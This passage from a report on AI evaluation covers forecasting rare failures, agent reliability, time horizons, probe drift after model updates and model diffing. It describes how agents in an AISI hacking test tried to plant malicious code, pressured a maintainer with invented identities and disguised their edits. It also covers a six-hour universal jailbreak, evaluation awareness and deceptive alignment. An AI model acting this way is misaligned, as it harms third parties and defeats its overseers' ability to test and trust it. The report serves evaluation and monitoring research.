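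Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on four Anthropic models, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are the more harmful mistake because they give a developer false confidence.

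They also forecast behaviour across applications. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions, each setting the model up as an assistant for some field, and measured how likely the model was to choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. This matters to a developer whose customers will each write their own instructions, although multiple-choice answers may not reliably predict what a model does in open-ended work.

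The method can require more computation than the small number of queries suggests. For most experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. But a wrong dose in a letter can be worded in many ways. When the researchers sampled whole answers, they needed at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries. Their predictions of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were then correct 75% of the time.

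The forecasts also assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If nobody tested Hungarian dose questions, the fitted line contains no information about them, however well it fits. The study extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000 at most, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million. For the public chat, a forecast can therefore show that a danger is probably closer than a clean test suggests, but it only weakly supports a claim that the danger is absent.

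### Repeated runs and rewording

Most benchmarks run each task once and report accuracy, the share of tasks the system gets right. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks and fails at the rest. The other has a 60% chance of succeeding each time it runs any task. A company could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but it couldn't predict whether the second would succeed on a given run.

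Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each of $T$ tasks several times. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, outcome consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t-1)^2.$$

The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.04. Real agents fall in between. Khanal and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at customer-service tasks, but in all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on $0.61^8$, or about 2%, of tasks. So the model could do some of the tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

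Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks with a simulated customer and a database. They ran each task five times, reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but consistency remained low, and overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways and don't always use the same one.

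Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats. Rewording the tasks caused more trouble, and its effect varied considerably between models. This matters for any service that takes requests in ordinary language, because a customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same treatment as one who writes "cancel my subscription". The study measures robustness to rewording as accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio can miss instability. If rewording turns 10% of the tasks from successes into failures and another 10% from failures into successes, the ratio is still 1, so testers should also count how many individual results change.

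The result for changed formats may not extend to other kinds of change. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agents that operate a computer become less reliable when the environment changes but the task stays the same. It also found that removing randomness from the model's choice of words did not consistently help, since an agent sometimes needs to vary its approach after a small change.

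An unreliable agent would be less of a problem if its stated confidence showed when it was likely to be wrong. Recent models have become better calibrated, which means their stated confidence more closely matches how often they are right. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports don't help users choose which results to check. On the research tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found no clear improvement in models' ability to tell their successes from their failures, and some of the newest models did worse.

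Two task sets, each tested with one agent set-up, are a narrow basis for conclusions about general-purpose systems. The tests also need checking. The customer-service set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. Leaving those tasks out made many agents look better calibrated, because confident, correct answers no longer counted as mistakes.

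### How errors accumulate over a long task

If an agent has to get 100 steps right, and each has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of completing the task is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

To complete the task 99% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of 99.99% per step. This is why an agent that rarely makes a mistake can still be unreliable over a long assignment. The calculation assumes that any mistake is fatal and that mistakes are independent, but a real agent may run a test, notice an error and repair it, or it may misread the task at the start and build everything else on that misreading.

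Studies disagree about which effect is stronger. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. Part of the drop may be because later steps are harder. Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, and give two models as examples. They count a long task as four short ones, so if errors were independent, a model that completes a share $p$ of short tasks should complete $p^4$ of long ones. But in their own figures, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than this predicts.

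One finding suggests that long tasks are also harder from the beginning. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent finished the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. These runs failed before many errors could accumulate. Giving the agent a notepad to record important facts did not improve results on long tasks for any of the ten models.

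### Comparing 50% and 80% time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how it summarises an agent's ability on long tasks as a time horizon. Human experts first attempt each task, and their times measure its length. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. Both horizons are based on how long tasks take human experts, not on how long an agent can work alone.

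The 80% horizon is much shorter. If the agent had a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work, as Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed, its success rate on a task of length $t$ would be

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of $T_{50}$. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has since revised his model. He now thinks the chance of failure per minute probably falls as a task continues, which makes agents better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than he had predicted.

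*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a curve like METR's cannot show this, because it mixes changes in risk during a task with differences between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half a rate of 1 per hour. Success is then 64% on one-hour tasks and 34% on four-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 64% at one hour would give only 16% at four. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall with length because nearly all the successes at four hours come from the tasks with the lower rate.

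In METR's data, tasks of similar length differ widely in how reliably an agent completes them. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent fails because certain tasks are beyond its ability or because risk accumulates in every task. The operator's remedy depends on which is true. If some tasks are reliably within the agent's ability, the operator can identify them and assign only those. If risk accumulates in every task, it would help more to divide the work and check it between parts.

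Time horizons are less useful for strict reliability requirements. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, since measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Extrapolating from the 50% horizon doesn't solve this, because the result depends heavily on the assumed relationship between task length and failure. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, while a curve that fits a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies only about two minutes.

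Suppose the company with the coding agent wants it to succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks. If the 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, the agent would need a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, still a small number. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one mistake had reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Its tasks are also mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier work. The company would therefore have to test the agent on a sample of its own long tasks, several times each.

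### Measuring resistance to attack

An attacker needs only one input that works, so testers of safeguards measure how much skill, access and time it takes to find one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests.

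OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI was unable to verify the final version. The public therefore has an independent result for a version that OpenAI changed before launch, but only OpenAI's own account of the version people use. The fix may well have worked, but blocking attacks that testers have already verified doesn't show how long it would take to find a new one. Under a requirement for attack resistance, the developer should have to repeat the independent test after any repair, on the version it intends to release.

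For some narrow systems, a mathematical guarantee can replace the search for attacks. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti et al., 2022) describes certified robustness, which guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a stated range, such as every picture in which no pixel changes by more than a certain amount. Such a guarantee requires a measure of distance between inputs. Two requests can mean the same thing but share almost no words, so a guarantee covering only small changes to the text would miss many of the rewordings an attacker could try.

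### Harmful actions that a task score misses

A task score records whether the agent reached its goal. In July 2026, AISI discovered that some agents in a routine test of hacking skills had acted against real people and organizations while trying to reach their goals. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

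In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent left messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same problem, and later agents found and used its old accounts. AISI has found no resulting harm. A score for solving the hacking problem would not have shown any of this behavior. AISI learned of it because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine.

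Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The 9 in 43 figure should not be read as Mythos 5's rate of misbehaviour, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later runs built on what earlier ones had left. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the problem within the rules, but agents also took such actions in some runs where they had everything they needed.

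The incident shows that a test of an agent should examine every action as well as the final result. Rabanser and colleagues do this for their customer-service tasks, where a language model reads each run and looks for violations such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. They combine frequency and severity in a single score,

$$1 - P(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}],$$

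with a severity of 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a serious violation in 1%. The researchers keep this score out of their overall average because an average could hide rare, severe failures, but as the example shows, the score itself can hide them too. The company with the coding agent should count serious violations separately and set a limit for them that no gain in useful work can offset.

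### When a model recognises a test

To infer a system's behaviour in use from a test, the tester has to assume that it behaves the same way in both. The assumption can fail if the model recognises the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of test cases and fails at a rate $f_T$ on those, but at a rate $f_U$ when it believes the situation is real. The test measures

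$$q f_T + (1-q) f_U,$$

while the operator needs to know $f_U$. In the worst case for the operator, the model never fails when it recognises a test. A clean result on $n$ tests then supports a limit of only

$$f_U \approx \frac{3}{(1-q)n}.$$

If the model recognises 90% of the cases as tests, 30,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of the cases, the tests support no limit. The operator can't measure this proportion directly, as Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

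A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a fictional exercise may do things it would otherwise avoid. This may have happened in AISI's tests. AISI is not certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and describes its analysis so far as mixed.

Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by using realistic material. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use to keep them representative, and real conversations should also be harder to recognise as tests. For an agent, realism means working tools and connections, and AISI's experience shows what those can lead to. Testers can also run the same cases at two levels of realism. If the failure rate changes, the less realistic test is a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use. If it doesn't, the model may behave the same way in tests and in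 use, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

The most worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing while pursuing a different goal. Barez and colleagues point out that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to it. More behavioural tests would not help, because such a model would pass them too.

Even without deception, a test can't show why a system passed. If the hospital finds no wrong doses in 3,000 drafts for each type of note, the result supports the hospital's limit for patients like those in the sample. But if nearly all of those patients took the usual dose, a tool that ignored their records could also have passed.

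## Keeping the evidence valid as the model and its uses change

The hospital's 3,000 clean drafts support its limit for the model, software and kinds of letter it tested. All three will change, and so will the doctors' habits. Owotogbe and colleagues note that such changes can make earlier results less representative of the current system. Someone therefore has to notice when a result no longer applies, which is harder with interpretability tools than with most software because these tools rarely fail visibly.

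### Four ways evidence expires

Inputs drift as the world changes. If the hospital starts prescribing a new class of medicines, doctors may correct more drafts, and more letters will mention medicines that were absent from the test set. A probe does not signal this change, because it scores any input, familiar or not. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) set the thresholds of four probes so that each caught 90% of the unsafe requests in one public collection. On toxic requests from another collection, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34%, even though the model had not changed.

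The developer may also fine-tune or replace the model. The operator may see a new version number, a different writing style, or no change at all if the product name stays the same. Updates usually leave the number of activations unchanged, so an old probe runs without an error message. A sparse autoencoder still produces features and an activation verbaliser still writes fluent sentences, even if they are no longer accurate. Some of these tools do remain accurate. Tsatsos cites an earlier comparison in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as a newly trained one. For a small Gemma model, however, the old autoencoder reconstructed the updated model's activations poorly.

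Tools and surrounding software can change while the model stays fixed. If new scanning software moves the dose to a different line, the letter tool receives a different text from the same record. The error logs may stay empty because every component is running normally. The standard instructions a provider places before each conversation matter too. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, a probe flagged harmless but alarming-sounding requests about five times as often after an update of Llama 3 that also added default instructions. The results do not show how much of the increase came from the instructions and how much from the new weights. An operator who receives both changes in one release has the same problem.

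People adapt in ways that can make the figures look better. If doctors come to trust the drafts and stop reading them, they will correct fewer errors, and edits will fall just as they would if the drafts had improved. Attackers who find a phrasing that scores below a probe's threshold will trigger fewer alarms, as if attacks had become rarer. To tell whether an improvement is real, the operator needs a check that doesn't depend on the people who adapted. For example, a pharmacist could compare a random sample of signed letters with the patients' records.

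### How an update moves the false-alarm rate

*Operating-Point Failure* trained probes to detect harmful requests on one version of an open model, set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and applied both unchanged to the next version. It tested 18 combinations of update and prompt collection, covering 16 updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven.

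The largest rise came when Mistral-7B went from its base version to its instruction-tuned version. False alarms increased from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. A simple model shows how this can happen. If the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share above a threshold $T$ is

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

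where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update adds 1.3 standard deviations to every score, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and the rate rises to about 15%. The scores of harmful requests rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. In the real update the spread of the scores can change as well, and the researchers needed both the mean and the spread to account for most of their results.

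On Mistral-7B, the probe also caught more harmful requests after the update, 79% instead of 40%, so the operator would mainly notice the extra alarms. Between two versions of Mistral's instruction-tuned model, false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of harmful requests caught fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC again barely changed. This opposite failure is easier to miss, because an operator who watched only the number of alarms would think the probe had improved.

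Operators can detect both failures with little computation and no new labels. They keep the harmless requests used to set the threshold, run them through the new model, and count how many now trigger an alarm. Across many layers of the models in the first part of the study, this check flagged 94% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. A check based on the AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved. Choosing a new threshold from 1,000 stored harmless requests brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target, but did not always restore detection. On Mistral-7B, the probe with the new threshold caught 35% of harmful requests, compared with 40% before the update.

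Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found more damage to the ranking itself. Duan applied unchanged probes for four properties to two models after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. The same drop occurred in 43% of cases with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights, and in 54% when a quantized model was fine-tuned. Probes for personal information deteriorated most often. The most stable probes were those that separate unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording, the task Tsatsos also used for training. Duan's probes read only the last token of each prompt, while those in *Operating-Point Failure* averaged over many tokens. This may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, but nobody has tested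 it directly.

The information a probe reads usually survives fine-tuning, even when the old probe fails. Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model, learning a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by Duan's AUROC-based criterion. *Operating-Point Failure* tested such mappings too, and one common type left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. An operator who uses this repair should therefore check the threshold afterwards.

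### Moving a probe to a successor model

If an operator could move a probe to each new model, they would not have to label new examples and train another probe. Tsatsos tested whether this works with four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each had two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1 (a form of distillation). Tsatsos trained the probes on 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process and killing a person.

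In the successors, the direction that separates the two groups had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Under simple assumptions, a probe affected only by a rotation of $\theta$ would keep $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the groups, or 82% at 35 degrees. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%. Across all eight successors, their AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second collection of prompts. One likely reason the rotation did not reduce accuracy more is that part of it was at right angles to the probe's weights and so did not affect the score. The angle did not predict how much accuracy changed, so measuring it cannot replace testing the probe.

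A probe can keep its ranking of prompts and still be a poor filter. At their default threshold, the four probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the original models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled successors. The public chat could therefore block a nurse who asks which dose of a medicine is fatal. The average user would see few false alarms, because the original probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes seem to respond partly to alarming words. On the second collection, their AUROC was 0.67 to 0.84, while a classifier given only the text reached 0.64.

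These results are encouraging for an operator who wants to keep a probe's ranking, but all the models came from two families, and the distilled ones were all made with the same recipe. The operator would still need to choose a threshold using harmless requests from the actual service, including ones that sound dangerous.

### Giving two models a common coordinate system

Successors trained from the same base model have closely related activations, but models trained separately do not, even if they have the same number of layers and activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which match in both respects, and the probes did no better than chance.

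Their solution is to describe each text by how close it is to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. The operator runs the anchors $a_1,\ldots,a_k$ through each model once. For a new text $x$, let $g(x)$ be the activations from all of the model's layers, joined into one long list. The new coordinates are the angles

$$r_i(x)=\arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right).$$

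With 300 anchors, every text has 300 coordinates, however large the model is. Each coordinate is the angle to a particular anchor, so it has the same meaning in both models. Rotating all of a model's activations together leaves these angles unchanged. If two models place texts in similar positions relative to the anchors, a probe trained on the coordinates from one can work on the other without any labels from the new model.

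Bakker and Louizos tested this on three tasks: predicting the correct answer to a trivia question, detecting unsafe replies, and predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct. For each new model, they used the probe that had transferred best among the other models. The table gives the AUROC. In the last column, both the model and the collection of texts were new to the probe.

| Task and training data | Same model and data | New model | New model and data |
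|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct trivia answers, average | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.861 |
| Unsafe replies, trained on BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.651 |
| Unsafe replies, trained on Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Correct mathematical solutions | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.705 |

Changing only the model lowered the probe's performance only slightly on average, but changing the data as well lowered it much more in one direction of the safety task. BeaverTails contains curated prompts, while Toxic-chat contains real conversations, which lay farther from the BeaverTails anchors. Distance to the nearest anchor might therefore warn that a probe is being used on unfamiliar data. On mathematics, however, the transferred probe did better with both new data and a new model than an ordinary probe, which scored 0.630, did with new data alone.

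Transfer can also fail completely. The mathematics probe scored about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. The information was present, but the old probe could not use it, and its outputs alone would not have revealed the failure. Bakker and Louizos also report that transfer loses more performance at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10% than the AUROC suggests. An operator can use anchors to get a monitor running quickly on a new model, but needs some labelled examples from that model before relying on the monitor.

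In a separate test on fine-tuned versions of two Qwen models, the anchored probes lost less accuracy than ordinary ones. This suggests that anchors can help with routine updates as well as a change of supplier.

### Comparing internals before and after an update

Model diffing compares the features or circuits of two models to look for problems that an update has introduced and nobody was monitoring. Recalibrating existing probes does not reveal such problems. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare model diffing to programmers reviewing the changed lines of a program instead of rereading all of it.

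A common tool is the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for both models. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i^A$ for rebuilding the activations of model A and another, $d_i^B$, for model B. The ratio

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

is close to 1 if only model A uses the feature, close to 0 if only model B does, and about 0.5 if they share it. Training tends to favour shared features, because those help to rebuild both sets of activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the list for features that can contribute to only one model. In tests on artificial data this found more of the real differences, but usually also more false ones.

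Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature in GPT-OSS connected with refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Changing the feature's strength switched the refusal on or off, which is causal evidence that it influences the behaviour. The two models came from different developers, so the comparison is closer to a change of supplier than to an update. For updates, they report that Anthropic used diffing during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviour linked to recognising evaluations emerged.

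*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares methods on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned in narrow ways. The paper's own method found a feature related to the new behaviour in all ten models, while an earlier crosscoder did so in six. Ordinary updates change many things at once, so their effects may be harder to isolate than those of narrow fine-tuning.

A reported difference is only a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that current methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Given the rotations that Tsatsos measured, an operator should expect some false reports. The operator can check a report by changing the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes, then looking for the same behaviour in ordinary tests.

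The hospital and its software supplier usually can't run a crosscoder because they have no access to the model's activations. They can instead send the same prompts to both versions and have a language model summarise how the replies differ. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison in which this approach matched a method based on sparse autoencoders on many measures and found more of the broad differences in behaviour. It could still miss a change that appears only in rare situations, since the prompts may not cover them.

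### How many examples recalibration takes

Suppose the public chat's probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the operator wants to know whether an update has raised it to 0.2%. At 100 million requests a day, that would mean 100,000 extra false alarms daily. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a mistaken warning if the rate hasn't changed, and wants an 80% chance of a warning if it has doubled. With $p_0=0.001$ and $p_1=0.002$, the number of harmless examples needed is approximately

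$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2\approx 8{,}000.$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. Among 8,000 examples, the operator should expect 8 false alarms at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would issue a warning at 13 or more. Because the number of alarms must be whole, the actual chance of a mistaken warning is about 6% rather than 5%.

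Larger changes can be detected with far fewer examples. About 20 harmless ones would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 15%, as happened with Mistral-7B. An operator who wants the same assurance for each group of users needs more. For twelve languages at 8,000 examples each, the total is 96,000. Collecting and checking these prompts is likely to be most of the work, because the model only has to process them, not answer them.

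The operator also has to check that the probe still catches attacks. About 70 harmful examples are enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 90% to 80% with the same error rates, if the examples resemble current attacks. The harmless examples must be representative too. *Operating-Point Failure* discusses another study in which resetting a threshold restored the false-alarm rate only when the examples came from the population on which the threshold had been validated.

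### A maintenance routine

The operator should store each test set with a version number, and record which versions of the model, instructions, tools and thresholds produced each result. Two test sets, one fixed and one drawn from current use, are more useful than one. Running the old and new models on both can show whether failures increased because of an update or because of drift in the inputs. If both models produce faulty drafts for 0.1% of the hospital's old letters and 0.4% of this month's letters, the letters have changed, and going back to the old model would not help. If the new model fails on 0.4% of both sets and the old one on 0.1% of both, the update caused the increase. This comparison is possible only if the supplier keeps the old version available for a while after releasing the new one.

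The fixed set should stay private, because a model trained on the hospital's test letters could do well on them without having improved. *Operating-Point Failure* reports that 7,598 examples had to be removed from one public fine-tuning collection because their prompts also appeared in the study's test data.

Between updates, the operator can monitor samples of live use. Harmful requests are so rare on the public chat that the share of requests that trigger an alarm nearly equals the false-alarm rate. The service receives 8,000 requests in about seven seconds, so a doubling of that share would show almost immediately, without any labels. Someone would then have to read a sample of the alarms to learn whether the probe has shifted or a wave of attacks has begun.

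Missed attacks are much harder to find by random sampling. If the probe's detection rate fell from 90% to 50%, it would miss 500 of the 1,000 harmful requests each day, or about 1 in 200,000 of the requests that trigger no alarm. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have only a 5% chance of seeing a missed attack. The operator should therefore test the probe regularly with known and newly written attacks, and use the random sample to find new kinds of ordinary use.

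Some events should trigger a new audit even if the figures have not changed. Duan recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. An operator with many probes can start with those most likely to deteriorate. Duan could partly predict which ones would, using information available before the update, but advises against replacing measurement with such predictions. Revalidating a circuit means repeating the ablation tests on the new version of the model, because a different mechanism may now produce the same behaviour.

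The table lists possible triggers for the three products. A failed check leads to a new audit of the claims in the third column, and the fallback applies until the audit is complete.

| Event | First check | Claims to audit again | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the shared model | Fixed and recent test sets on both versions; every probe's threshold | All claims for all three products | Stay on the old version |
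| New scanning or record software | Drafts from the same records before and after | Hospital letters | Doctors write the letters themselves |
| Chat alarm rate doubles or halves | Read a sample of alarms; run known attacks | Misuse monitoring | A second language model reads the riskiest requests |
| Doctors' edits fall sharply | A pharmacist checks signed letters | Hospital letters, including the doctor's review | A second person checks every dose |
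| New tool or wider permissions for the coding agent | Repeat the attack test with the new set-up | Unauthorised changes | Remove the new tool or permission |

The operator also has to test the fallbacks. It cannot stay on the old version if the supplier has shut it down. Having a language model read every chat request could double the cost of the service, so the operator must decide in advance which requests the model will read and whether to refuse the others or leave them unmonitored. The hospital needs enough doctors with time to write discharge letters by hand, and it may not have them after two years of using the letter tool.

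## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The hospital now has test results, its supplier's findings about the model's internals, a monitoring plan and a fallback. Its managers still have to decide whether these justify using the letter tool. That depends first on how people have worded their claims.

### Wording a claim to match its evidence

Failing to find a particular circuit among the components we examined may be very weak evidence that no such circuit exists.

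Suppose the software firm thinks there is an even chance that the model contains a mechanism for replacing a patient's dose with the usual one. Researchers look for the mechanism and don't find it. Let $\pi$ be the firm's initial probability, $c$ the chance that the mechanism, if it exists, lies in the part the researchers examined, and $s$ the chance that they would recognise it there. The probability that it exists is now

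$$\frac{\pi(1-cs)}{1-\pi cs}.$$

If $c$ is 5% and $s$ is 80%, the probability falls from 50% to 49%. If $c$ is 90% instead, it falls to 22%. Researchers usually start with the components most likely to matter, so $c$ can be higher than the share of neurons they examined, but they should explain why. They can estimate $s$ by planting known mechanisms and counting how many they find. In the AuditBench tests, the auditing agent found a planted behaviour in only 58% of runs with the best tool.

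The table gives supported and overstated wordings for some invented results about the letter tool.

| Result | Supported claim | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| No substituting mechanism among the 5% of neurons examined | "We found none in this part of the model" | "The model never substitutes doses" |
| A probe identifies the source of the dose in 95% of test drafts | "This layer contains information about the source" | "The model uses this information" |
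| Suppressing a circuit changes the dose in 240 of 400 typed drafts | "The circuit affects the dose in many drafts like these" | "This circuit determines the dose" |
| 3,000 drafts from typed notes, no wrong dose | "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 such drafts are wrong, with 95% confidence" | "The tool gets doses right" |
| No mention of deception in 500 descriptions of activations | "These descriptions did not mention deception" | "The model is not deceptive" |

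Professional assessors face the same problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess, including "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" and "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". Finding no attempts in the records they search would support the first claim only as far as the second is true, because an undetectable attempt would leave the same records. The agreement lets Apollo publish the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

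### A checklist for interpretability findings

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability to produce claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could prove false. Five questions help to establish whether a particular finding is ready for use in a decision:

1. Coverage: which inputs, layers and components did the researchers examine, and how did they choose them?
2. Causal test: does changing the feature or circuit change the behaviour, and by more than an equally large random change?
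3. Simple baseline: does the finding help more than a cheaper method, such as reading the output?
4. Unseen uses: does it hold for kinds of input that the researchers did not use to find it?
5. Rival explanations: what else could have produced the same result, and has anyone tested for it?

Suppose the model's developer tells the software firm that it has found a feature for "dose copied from the record". The firm hopes to use this feature as an alarm, sending a draft back to the doctor whenever the feature is inactive.

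The developer examined one of 32 layers, using 400 drafts written from typed notes. When it suppressed the feature, the draft gave the usual dose instead of the patient's in 240 cases. Suppressing random features of equal strength had the same effect in 8 cases. The feature therefore affects the dose, but the other 160 drafts must have got the right dose some other way. An alarm based on this feature alone could go off when nothing was wrong.

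The baseline is a bigger problem because, for typed notes, an ordinary program can compare the dose in the draft with the dose in the record and catch every mismatch. The feature adds nothing there, even if the science behind it is sound. It could still be useful for scanned notes, which the program can't read reliably, but the developer didn't test any.

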